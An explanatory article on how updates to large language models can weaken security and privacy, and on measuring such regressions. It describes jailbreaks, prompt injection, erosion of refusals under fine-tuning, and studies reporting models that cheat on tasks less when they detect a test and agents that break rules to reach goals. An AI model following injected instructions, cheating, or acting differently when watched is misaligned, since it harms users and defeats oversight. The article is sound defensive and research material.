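# Security and privacy regressions in new versions of large language models, and the difficulty of tracking vulnerabilities across updates

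## What changes when a language model is updated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of writing, not from rules written by programmers. The organisation that trains a model and releases or serves it is called its provider. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google revise their models, replace them with successors and adjust the software around them many times a year. A successor usually does better on average, but it can lose a protection that the older version had. For example, it might answer a request that the older version refused, or reveal private text that the older version withheld. Engineers call the loss of something that used to work a regression. A security regression is the loss of a security or privacy property in a newer version.

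Regressions often harm people who had no part in the change. Many organisations that use language models are deployers, meaning they build a product on a model that somebody else trained. Suppose an online furniture shop builds a support assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, drafts replies, and can issue refunds without staff approval. Before launch, the shop checked that the assistant refunds only genuine, recent orders and never tells one customer about another. Some months later, the provider changes something. Whether the shop's checks still hold depends a good deal on what the provider changed, because "the model" can refer to several things.

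### How training produces a version

A model consists of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between two units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. Large models have billions of weights, which store everything the model has learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides language model training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful or to refuse anything. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) and by rewarding outputs they want and penalising those they don't (reinforcement learning), often guided by human preferences. Much of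 what deployers consider good behaviour, including refusals, comes from this second, much cheaper stage. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, then fix the weights and release the model. A version is one identifiable state of the model, such as a dated release.

Pretraining is expensive, so providers more often make improvements by fine-tuning the existing model or changing the system around it than by repeating pretraining.

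### The layers of a deployed model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The furniture shop also uses a system, even if it only sends requests to the provider's programming interface (API) and gets replies.

| Layer | What it does in the support assistant | Who can change it |
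|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the email and the instructions into a reply or a refund request | Provider |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions ahead of every conversation, such as the refund policy | The shop for its own prompt; the provider for the prompts in its own products |
| Safeguard classifiers | Screen emails or replies with a separate model, and block or redirect some | Provider, and the shop if it adds its own |
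| Routing | Decides which model answers a given request | Provider, partly the shop |
| Tools | Look up orders, issue refunds, search the web | Whoever supplies the tool |
| Default settings | Fix, for instance, how long the model reasons when nobody has specified it | Provider or shop |

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The best-documented case comes from Claude Code, a programming assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published by Anthropic, traces a month of user complaints in spring 2026 to three changes, none of them to the weights. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times. On March 26 it shipped a change meant to discard old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, but a bug made the software keep discarding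 it at every turn, and Claude seemed forgetful. On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. By April 20 Anthropic had undone or fixed all three. Each change had affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and the company's own tests did not reproduce it at first.

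The complaints were about quality rather than security, but a setting that affects how carefully a model works could also affect how carefully it handles a suspicious refund demand. The changes affected products built with Anthropic's kit for making agents (models that act through tools), but not customers who called the API directly.

System prompts can change for older models as well as new ones. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic had also added a line from the Claude Opus 4.5 prompt to the prompts of the existing Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on November 19, 2025. Anthropic publishes the core prompts of its chat apps, but Willison later concluded that it leaves out important blocks of text that depend on which features are switched on in a session. He based this on Claude's own description of its instructions, which is suggestive but weaker evidence than the instructions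 themselves.

Safeguard classifiers can also be updated separately from the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because it feared misuse in weapons work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it on new data produced from those rules. In its tests, biology questions went to the weaker model about 85% less often, yet the name "Fable 5" didn't change. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own platforms on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow, so for a while two deployers of Fable 5 could have had different filters. Google sells a filter separately from any model, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a new detection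 model for jailbreaks and prompt injection (both explained below) in May 2026, a third version of the filter in July and a fourth in September.

According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests that the classifiers flag for offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged for biology go to Opus 5. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. A customer who asks the furniture shop about the toxicity of a wood preservative could in principle trigger one. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and show a notice. API customers have to set up switching themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code with a note that the model stopped, so software that checks only the code would miss the block.

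Updates can also change the tools a model uses. When Google replaced the May 2026 version of its Antigravity agent in September, it warned developers who run the tools on their own machines that the built-in set had changed. The new agent edits a range of lines, where the old one rewrote the whole file. Google shut down the old agent 18 days after the new one appeared. Fixes to the code that prepares a model's inputs can matter too. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, a bug in image encoding had been degrading how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna understood pictures. The company fixed it on September 25, 2026, three days after the models' release, without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

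### Snapshots, aliases and retirement dates

A deployer's main defence against unwanted change is to request a specific snapshot, which is a version of the model with fixed weights and its own name. If the deployer uses an alias instead, the provider can point that name at a different snapshot over time.

Aliases and snapshots can have similar names. From the 4.6 generation on, Anthropic's undated names, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, refer to fixed snapshots. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that they are aliases for the newest version. In theifprevious generation, claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. According to the same document, a snapshot's weights stay fixed, but request routing, safety classifiers and the logic that picks each next word may change. Anthropic names such changes as the most likely cause when a stable model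 starts to behave differently.

Providers often point an alias to a different model. OpenAI re-pointed its chat-latest alias, which follows the model in ChatGPT, on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026, each time recommending other models for production use. Google re-pointed gemini-flash-latest in January and again in May. Google Cloud defines its auto-updated aliases as always pointing to the latest stable model, which is more convenient for hobby projects than for software that pays out money.

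Snapshots are also temporary. Providers retire old models, partly to free computing capacity, and publish the dates. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI gives six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews, and reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 shuts down on December 11, 2026. Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude models they operate, so a model's retirement date can depend on where the customer bought access.

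What happens on the day also varies. A request to a retired Claude model fails with an error. Google has sometimes done the opposite: since October 8, 2026, requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which had become generally available only on August 13, go automatically to gemini-3.8-flash. The error would stop the furniture shop's refunds and somebody would notice within the hour. The rerouting keeps refunds flowing through a model that the shop may never have tested. (How a deployer might detect a change that nobody announced is a harder problem.)

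Researchers sometimes classify changes by size. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) use "upgrade" for a significant version change, such as the step from the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 to the January 2024 one, and "update" for gradual changes within a version, as with the undated gpt-3.5-turbo. The distinction helps in designing a study, because upgrades can be tested by comparing named snapshots, while updates require repeated measurements under one model name. For a deployer, the broader everyday sense of "update", which covers any change the provider makes to the model or its safeguards, is more useful. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its consequences. Adding one line to Claude Code's prompt had a detectable effect in an evaluation, and Liu and colleagues found that minor updates can worsen existing weaknesses.

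### Four terms for attacks

The US standards agency NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy and glossary of attacks on machine learning. Four terms matter most for updates.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should prevent. For example, suppose the assistant in a children's quiz app must not give away answers. A child might get them anyway by asking for a bedtime story in which an owl recites them.

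In *prompt injection*, an attacker, usually someone other than the user, hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them against the user's interest. Suppose an email to the furniture shop tells any assistant that reads it to sign off as a pirate. If the reply ends in "Arrr", the injection has worked. The same assistant can issue refunds, so an attacker could use this method to try to obtain one.

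*Memorisation* is a model's retention of specific training text that can later be extracted from it. Given the first sentence of a famous old novel, many models will continue the text word for word. The same behaviour becomes a privacy leak when the memorised text is a private person's address.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that a judge, human or automatic, counts as successful. If a tester sends 100 pirate emails and 12 replies come back in pirate talk, the rate is 12%. A stricter judge who requires a full pirate sentence might count only five. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 12% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.88^{10}$, or about 72%. A comparison of two versions therefore means little unless the attacks, the judge and the definition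 of success were the same for both.

### Why a new model comes without a list of changes

In ordinary software, a developer fixes a flaw by editing specific lines of the program, and a "diff" tool shows the old and new lines side by side. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a million-line program in which 50 lines have changed, and the reviewer reads only those 50. The edit may still have side effects, but reviewers know where to start looking, and the developer can tell customers which flaw the patch fixes.

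Training works differently. At each step an algorithm runs some examples through the model, measures the error $L$, and works out for every weight $w_i$ how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. Then it moves them all:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Ordinary training applies the rule to all the weights together, over thousands of steps. Some methods save compute by freezing most weights and training a small added set. Nobody chooses which weights should make the assistant ignore a refund demand hidden in an email, so nobody can say which weights later training must leave unchanged.

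When the old and new models share a design, the provider can subtract one set of weights from the other to find exactly how they differ. The result would be billions of small numbers, with no indication of which behaviours they affect. Testing can reveal only some of the changes in behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that a fixed set of evaluations detects only what its designers thought to measure, and can miss unexpected changes between revisions of a model.

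Some researchers are trying to build a tool that shows how behaviour differs between two models, much as a diff shows changes in code. This work is called model diffing. The method from Anthropic's fellowship programme breaks the internal activity of two models down into features, which are roughly the concepts each model works with, and looks for features that only one of them has. In one comparison, it found a feature in an OpenAI model that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text and that a DeepSeek model lacked. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the OpenAI model tried to write out song lyrics it would normally have refused to reproduce. A deployer would want to know about a missing refusal like this. But a single comparison can turn up thousands of features, few of which may matter, and as of March 2026 the researchers had tried the method only on fairly small open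 models, not on the frontier models that most deployers rent.

Problems in the text and code around a model are easier to find and fix than problems introduced by retraining. To find what had made Claude Code worse in April 2026, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from the system prompt, measured the effect of each, and deleted the one responsible. If retraining had caused the same drop, there would have been no line to delete, and the quickest fix would have been to return to the previous snapshot.

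## What counts as a security regression and how to measure one

Testers have to run the old and new versions of a model against the same attacks and compare the results, because nobody can identify a lost protection by inspecting the model's weights. They therefore need a testable definition of a security regression.

A newer version has a security regression if it no longer meets a security or privacy requirement that the older version met under the same conditions. For example, a furniture shop might require that its assistant never follow instructions in an email to issue a refund. The conditions include the attack, the system prompt, the tools, the settings and the number of attempts. Few models resist every attack, so a model usually meets a requirement if attacks succeed less often than a limit the tester set in advance.

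Drift is a broader term that covers any change in behaviour. If the assistant starts signing off with "Warm regards" instead of "Best wishes", it has drifted but is no less secure. A weakness that both versions share isn't a regression either. If the pirate email works on both, the update didn't cause the problem, and going back to the old version won't fix it.

Newly discovered attacks cause the most confusion. Suppose a provider updates its model in May, and in June a researcher publishes a new attack that works on it. The attack might also have worked on the April version, in which case the update didn't cause the weakness. The only way to find out is to test the attack on the April version, which may be impossible if the provider has retired it.

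### Negative flips

The basic unit for comparing two versions is the negative flip, which comes from image recognition. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it as an item that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. In security testing, a negative flip is an attack that failed against the old version but succeeds against the new one.

Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 attacks on both versions. The old version fails 40 and the new one fails 30, but 20 of those 30 are attacks that the old version resisted.

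| | New version resists | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version resists | 940 | 20 | 960 |
| Old version fails | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model fails against 40 of 1,000 test attacks, and an update fixes 30 of those failures but allows 20 attacks that used to fail. The failure rate drops from 4% to 3%, so the provider can truthfully report an improvement. But a deployer who had built a workaround for each of the 40 known failures has nothing in place for the 20 new ones. The 30 fixes don't make up for this, because an attacker needs only one attack that works.

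The negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* is the share of all cases that flip this way:

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{cases the old version resists and the new one fails}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{20}{1000} = 2\%$$

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 20/960, or 2.1%. The two rates are close here because the old version rarely failed. If the old version had failed 900 of the 1,000 cases and the new version had failed 20 of the other 100, the rates would be 2% of all cases and 20% of the cases the old version got right.

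A test set drawn only from past incidents can't reveal any negative flips, cases where the old version resisted an attack and the new one doesn't, because it contains only attacks that succeeded against the old version.

Negative flips are common in ordinary language tasks. In one of Sheng and Lu's examples, the old model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips after even slight changes to the training process. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in updates such as Llama 1 to Llama 2, and found more when the average gain was smaller. *FlipGuard* (2024) deals with regressions that arise when developers train a model to give answers people prefer.

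Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips in small open models from signals such as the model's confidence. No signal was best for every task and update, and the flips were not limited to questions that were hard for the old model. A tester who rechecks only the old version's least certain answers would therefore miss some flips. None of this work measured attacks, however, so it doesn't show how often security protections flip.

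### Where the definition is hard to apply

Providers sometimes loosen a rule on purpose. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities, though its safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky exchanges as those of its predecessor, Fable 5. The model is behaving correctly under Anthropic's new rule, but a deployer that required its assistant not to search code for vulnerabilities has lost a protection, so the change is a regression for that deployer. It may still improve security overall, because defenders also need to find vulnerabilities.

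A model can also become more dangerous without refusing any less. Suppose both versions refuse 95 of 100 dangerous requests, but the old version's five answers are vague and the new version's are precise and correct. A count of refusals shows no change. A scoring scheme called StrongREJECT would pick it up. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe how it works: a judge rates each answer's specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5, and a refusal scores zero. Any other answer scores

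$$z = \frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A vague answer rated 2 and 2 scores 0.25, while a precise one rated 5 and 4 scores 0.875. Nguyen and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successful attacks, so only the precise answer would count. If the requirement is that the model gives no working help, a change from the vague answer to the precise one is a regression even though no safeguard has weakened. The score is only a proxy for harm, because a convincing answer can still be wrong. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, an assumption that researchers increasingly question.

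Conversely, a version can look safer because it answers fewer requests. Suppose the furniture shop sends its assistant 100 emails with hidden instructions. The old version answers 80 and follows the hidden instructions in 8. The new one answers 40, follows the instructions in 6 and passes the other 60 emails to staff. The attack success rate falls from 8% to 6%, but among the emails the assistant answers, it rises from 10% to 15%. As long as staff catch the hidden instructions in the emails they receive, the shop is safer and the system as a whole hasn't regressed. If somebody later changes the settings so that fewer emails go to staff, more attacks may succeed.

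Refusals can distort published comparisons. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Claude models refused most often, which helped keep their harmfulness scores low. The newer GPT and Claude versions refused substantially less than their predecessors. A rise in harmfulness after such an update could simply mean that the model answers more requests. Testers should report refusals separately, including refusals of harmless requests, and shouldn't count a timeout or an error message as resistance.

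### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose an update doubles the true attack success rate from 2% to 4%. The number of attacks a tester needs to run on each version to detect this follows from the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.058}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}140$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed (the 5% level), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power). Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 3,820 attacks per version. A team with 100 attacks would expect two failures before the rate doubled from 2% to 4% and four after, a difference that chance could easily produce.

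Running the same attacks on both versions can help, because then only the attacks whose outcomes differ between versions matter. In the best case, where every old failure persists and the new version adds others, about 400 attacks are enough to detect the doubling. In the worked example, 30 cases improved and 20 got worse. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time, so even the example's average improvement might be luck.

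A perfect score also doesn't rule out a low failure rate. A version that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance ($0.99^{300}$) of passing 300 independent trials in a row. Even a rate that low matters when an attacker can keep trying.

These numbers hold only if the cases are independent, and rewordings of one attack aren't. Suppose the 1,140 attacks are ten attacks, each worded 114 ways. If results for rewordings of the same attack have a modest correlation of 0.1, the tester has to divide 1,140 by $1 + 113 \times 0.1 = 12.3$, which leaves the equivalent of about 93 independent cases.

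Adaptive attackers violate the assumptions. They learn from each refusal and repeat whichever attacks work, so the average result over a fixed list of attacks is a poor measure of what they can achieve. A fixed list can also make the new version look more secure than it is if testers developed the attacks against the old version, because the attacks weren't tailored to the new one. A fairer comparison gives the attacker the same time and number of attempts to adapt to each version.

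Published comparisons often neglect this. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first method could use the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second had only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. They argue that attack success rates are comparable when they are accurate estimates of the same quantity. They are right to require both accuracy and a shared quantity, because a larger sample doesn't correct for giving one method 392 tries and the other a single try.

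### Random outputs

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one run and work on the next. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time on both versions, running it once on each will produce an apparent negative flip, where it fails on the old version and works on the new one, 9% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.1$), even though its success rate hasn't changed.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions covering knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They ran each question 50 times on each model and counted it as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. Each of the three possible upgrades between these models brought both reliable improvements and reliable regressions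 on all three benchmarks. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but performance got reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions.

Xu and Wu then checked what a tester would have seen from one run per version. A single run showed a negative flip in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across all comparisons, along with 88 negative flips that were not reliable regressions. They chose benchmarks on which the models had room to change, so regressions would probably be less common on easier material. Attack results have the same randomness, so testing each version once can also miss security regressions and suggest false ones.

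An update can also change how random a model's outputs are. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the settings that control this randomness in two Llama 2 models. A single try succeeded about 20% of the time except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings), but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with the randomness. A more random default setting could therefore help attackers who retry, and a test that tries each attack only once could miss the change.

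### Judges, wording and old test sets

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation-based attack and got a success rate of 96.0% with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with one that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. They read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

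Even if the same judge scores both versions, it can make different errors on each and distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on one system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the other. A new style of refusing can also confuse a judge. Other researchers found that their judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. The best protection is for people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts separately for each version. Using several judges also helps to expose disagreements, and one study of Claude models, described later, uses five.

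The size of a measured regression also depends on how strict the scoring is. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 on following instructions when the format had to be exact, but only 0.04 points below when the scorer tolerated small differences in format. The 3.9-point drop is the relevant figure for a program that reads the reply automatically, as the shop's refund software might.

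Slightly rewording a prompt can change a model's behaviour, and different models respond best to different wordings. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 security papers on language models from 2023 and 2024 for nine common mistakes and found at least one in every paper. Sensitivity to wording, test material that may have leaked into training data, and uncertainty about the exact model version each affected more than a fifth of the papers.

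Leakage becomes a bigger problem as a test set ages. Later models may train on published attacks, so a successor could resist those attacks but still be vulnerable to new variants. When Evertz and colleagues put 20% of their test data into a model's fine-tuning data, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11.

Some tests become too easy to be useful. When Xu and Wu sampled 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used exam benchmark, only two were hard enough to show a change between models. Other test sets were poor from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities and found that answering only one of them would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Problems can also move outside what a fixed test measures. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of fairness, reports that the gap in the amounts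 funded founders received fell from €30,435 with one DeepSeek model to €9,403 with its successor. The successor would seem less biased by that measure, but the bias had moved elsewhere.

Testers can replace outdated attacks with new ones, but they have to run the new attacks on the old version too. Otherwise they can't tell whether a higher attack success rate means that the new version is weaker or that the new attacks are stronger.

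### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use might behave better during the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and it complicates comparisons between versions because newer models tend to have more of it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and real use and asked which was which. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's three models scored 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in order of release. Anthropic's scored 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89, but they ranged from the small Haiku to the large Opus, so size may explain part of the rise. Better detection doesn't necessarily show in a model's output. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified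 tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for security only if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude versions a task that tempts a model to cheat, with and without a sentence telling them they were in a benchmark. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% and 7%. The update therefore reduced cheating by 23 percentage points without the sentence and by 46 points with it. peralice calls the results of this quick, single-task experiment very tentative, but they show how a test can exaggerate an improvement.

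Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which making models more or less aware of a test changed their safety behaviour in different directions. In another, adding or removing explicit remarks about being tested barely changed open reasoning models' answers. Anthropic's own figures suggest the effect may be growing. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

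*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone can't reveal the gap between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, so more tests of the same kind won't help. A model that fails 2% of the time in testing could fail 2% or 20% of the time with real customers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A deployer can reduce the problem by building tests from real emails and monitoring the model after launch.

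### What comparisons across versions have found

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest audit of how scores change between versions. It tested 12 models, three successive generations from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), on five benchmarks. These covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and the line between safe and unsafe requests. Each benchmark had 200 items and was run with three prompt wordings, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 item-level decisions.

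From one generation to the next, scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 percentage points. Some movement would occur by chance even if the models stayed the same, but a simulation of that case gave an average of 2.22 points. The real movement was 3.6 times as large. Scores got worse in 19 of the 40 steps between generations (47.5%). On the two safety benchmarks, they got worse in 7 of the 16 steps, and Qwen declined at every step on both.

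Fan and colleagues conclude that a trust score applies to only one version and that testers should measure it again for each new release. Their evidence supports this conclusion, but it doesn't show that nearly half of all updates weaken security. The benchmarks contain ordinary questions rather than attacks, and two of them use rough stand-ins for human safety judgements. The models are small, with at most 12 billion weights. The researchers also kept only totals for each test, so nobody can count the negative flips.

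Some behaviour is more stable across versions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models' handling of toxic-language prompts changed little from one generation to the next. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, refusals of harmless requests rose from 6.62% to 8.61%, while compliance with harmful ones stayed below 0.12%. The paper concludes that one version represents its family reasonably well. That may hold for averages on simple prompts, where a rate already close to zero has little room to fall. But a stable average can still hide changes on individual prompts, with some switching from refusal to compliance and others from compliance to refusal.

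*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to what someone deploying an agent needs to know. It tests whether agents break rules to reach a goal. Nine models and their successors went through the same 40 scenarios, and the violation rate fell in five of the nine updates and rose in four. The largest rises were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large to be chance. The other two rises could be noise, because there were only 40 scenarios.

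## Why an update can weaken security

Comparing two versions of a model can show that the new one breaks rules the old one followed, but it may not show why. The cause matters because different causes need different fixes. Researchers and companies have described six ways an update can weaken security, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Further training erodes refusals

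If the examples used in further training include no dangerous requests, nothing rewards the model for continuing to refuse them, and as a side effect it can become less likely to refuse them.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety, a problem known since 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular, harmless instruction datasets, and both models became more likely to follow harmful instructions. The researchers suggested that the models might have forgotten their safety training, or that helpfulness and harmlessness might conflict.

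Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the forgetting explanation in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using only harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended on the type of data. After training on 1,600 general instructions, Llama 3.1 8B helped plan a bank robbery, a request it had previously refused, but it still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems. Repeating the same training with a different random seed also changed the share of harmful requests answered by up to 26 points.

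Cao and colleagues then examined the models' internal processing. A model converts each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's numbers, then applied it unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last word of the request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. Those versions still contained information about whether a request was harmful, but less of it was present where the answer starts. A probe shows what information the numbers contain, but it can't prove that the model uses it.

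Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by intervening in the models. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. They copied internal activity between the original and fine-tuned versions and found that the final layers controlled whether the model refused or complied. A few safety examples brought the refusals back. Making the answer open with a refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without retraining, which suggests the model had not forgotten what was harmful.

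*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, that it depends on a small share of the weights, and that the much larger volume of pretraining pulls the model back towards its old behaviour. The first two fit well with what Guo and colleagues found.

It is less clear how much of this applies to providers' own updates, because these experiments used ordinary data with no safety examples, whereas a provider can include some and retest before release. The risk is more direct for deployers who fine-tune. If the furniture shop had customised the old model on its own emails, it would have to repeat the training on the successor, and the second customised model could be less safe than the first even with identical data.

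### Can a provider guarantee that an update is safe?

Most defences against this erosion are rules of thumb, so the developer has to retest after every update. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead try to give a guarantee before the update happens. They look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible setting of the weights $w$ keeps the average error on the old task below a limit $\delta$:

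$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(w, x, y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } w \in T$$

Here $\phi$ is the error on input $x$ when the correct answer is $y$. In practice the region is a box, which gives each weight $w_i$ a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. The developer can train the model on any data by any method. Any weight that ends up outside its range then moves back to the nearest limit:

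$$w_i \leftarrow \min(\max(w_i, l_i), u_i)$$

The method proves that the whole box is safe by calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a tiny model multiplies two inputs, 3 and 5, each by its own weight, adds the results, and refuses if the total is above 1.5. If the first weight can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and the second anything from −0.2 to 0, the total must lie between 1.7 and 3.3, so the model refuses these inputs at every setting in the box. The method makes the box as large as it can while keeping the worst case within the limit, because a larger box leaves more room to learn new things.

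The guarantee covers the average score on the old task, whatever the new training data. Since the developer can only measure that average on a sample, the measured error has to stay below the limit by a safety margin. For errors scored from 0 to 1, with $N$ test examples and a probability $\beta$ of being wrong, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 3.9 percentage points. A developer who wants to promise a failure rate of at most 5% would therefore need a measured worst case of about 1.1%.

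The guarantee covers only an average, so it doesn't rule out negative flips. It also doesn't cover attacks unlike those in the sample, or changes to prompts and filters. The method is still far from working on a whole chat model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers and on single layers added to larger models, for tasks such as detecting hate speech. As networks get deeper, the calculated ranges become too wide to be useful, and the early layers may have almost no room to change.

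### Closer instruction-following

A language model receives its system prompt, the user's message and any documents as one stream of text, and must distinguish instructions to follow from material to process. Training a model to follow instructions better can therefore also make it better at following an attacker's instructions, unless the training also teaches it which sources to obey.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) shows how greater ability can make a model less secure. Researchers gave models a task and put conflicting instructions into documents. The smallest Qwen3 model followed one such instruction 26% of the time, a medium one 74% and the largest 95%. The smallest resisted mainly because it couldn't carry out the competing instruction. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) describes a similar trend for instructions that aren't malicious, with larger models less robust to stray instructions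 such as to-do notes left in a document.

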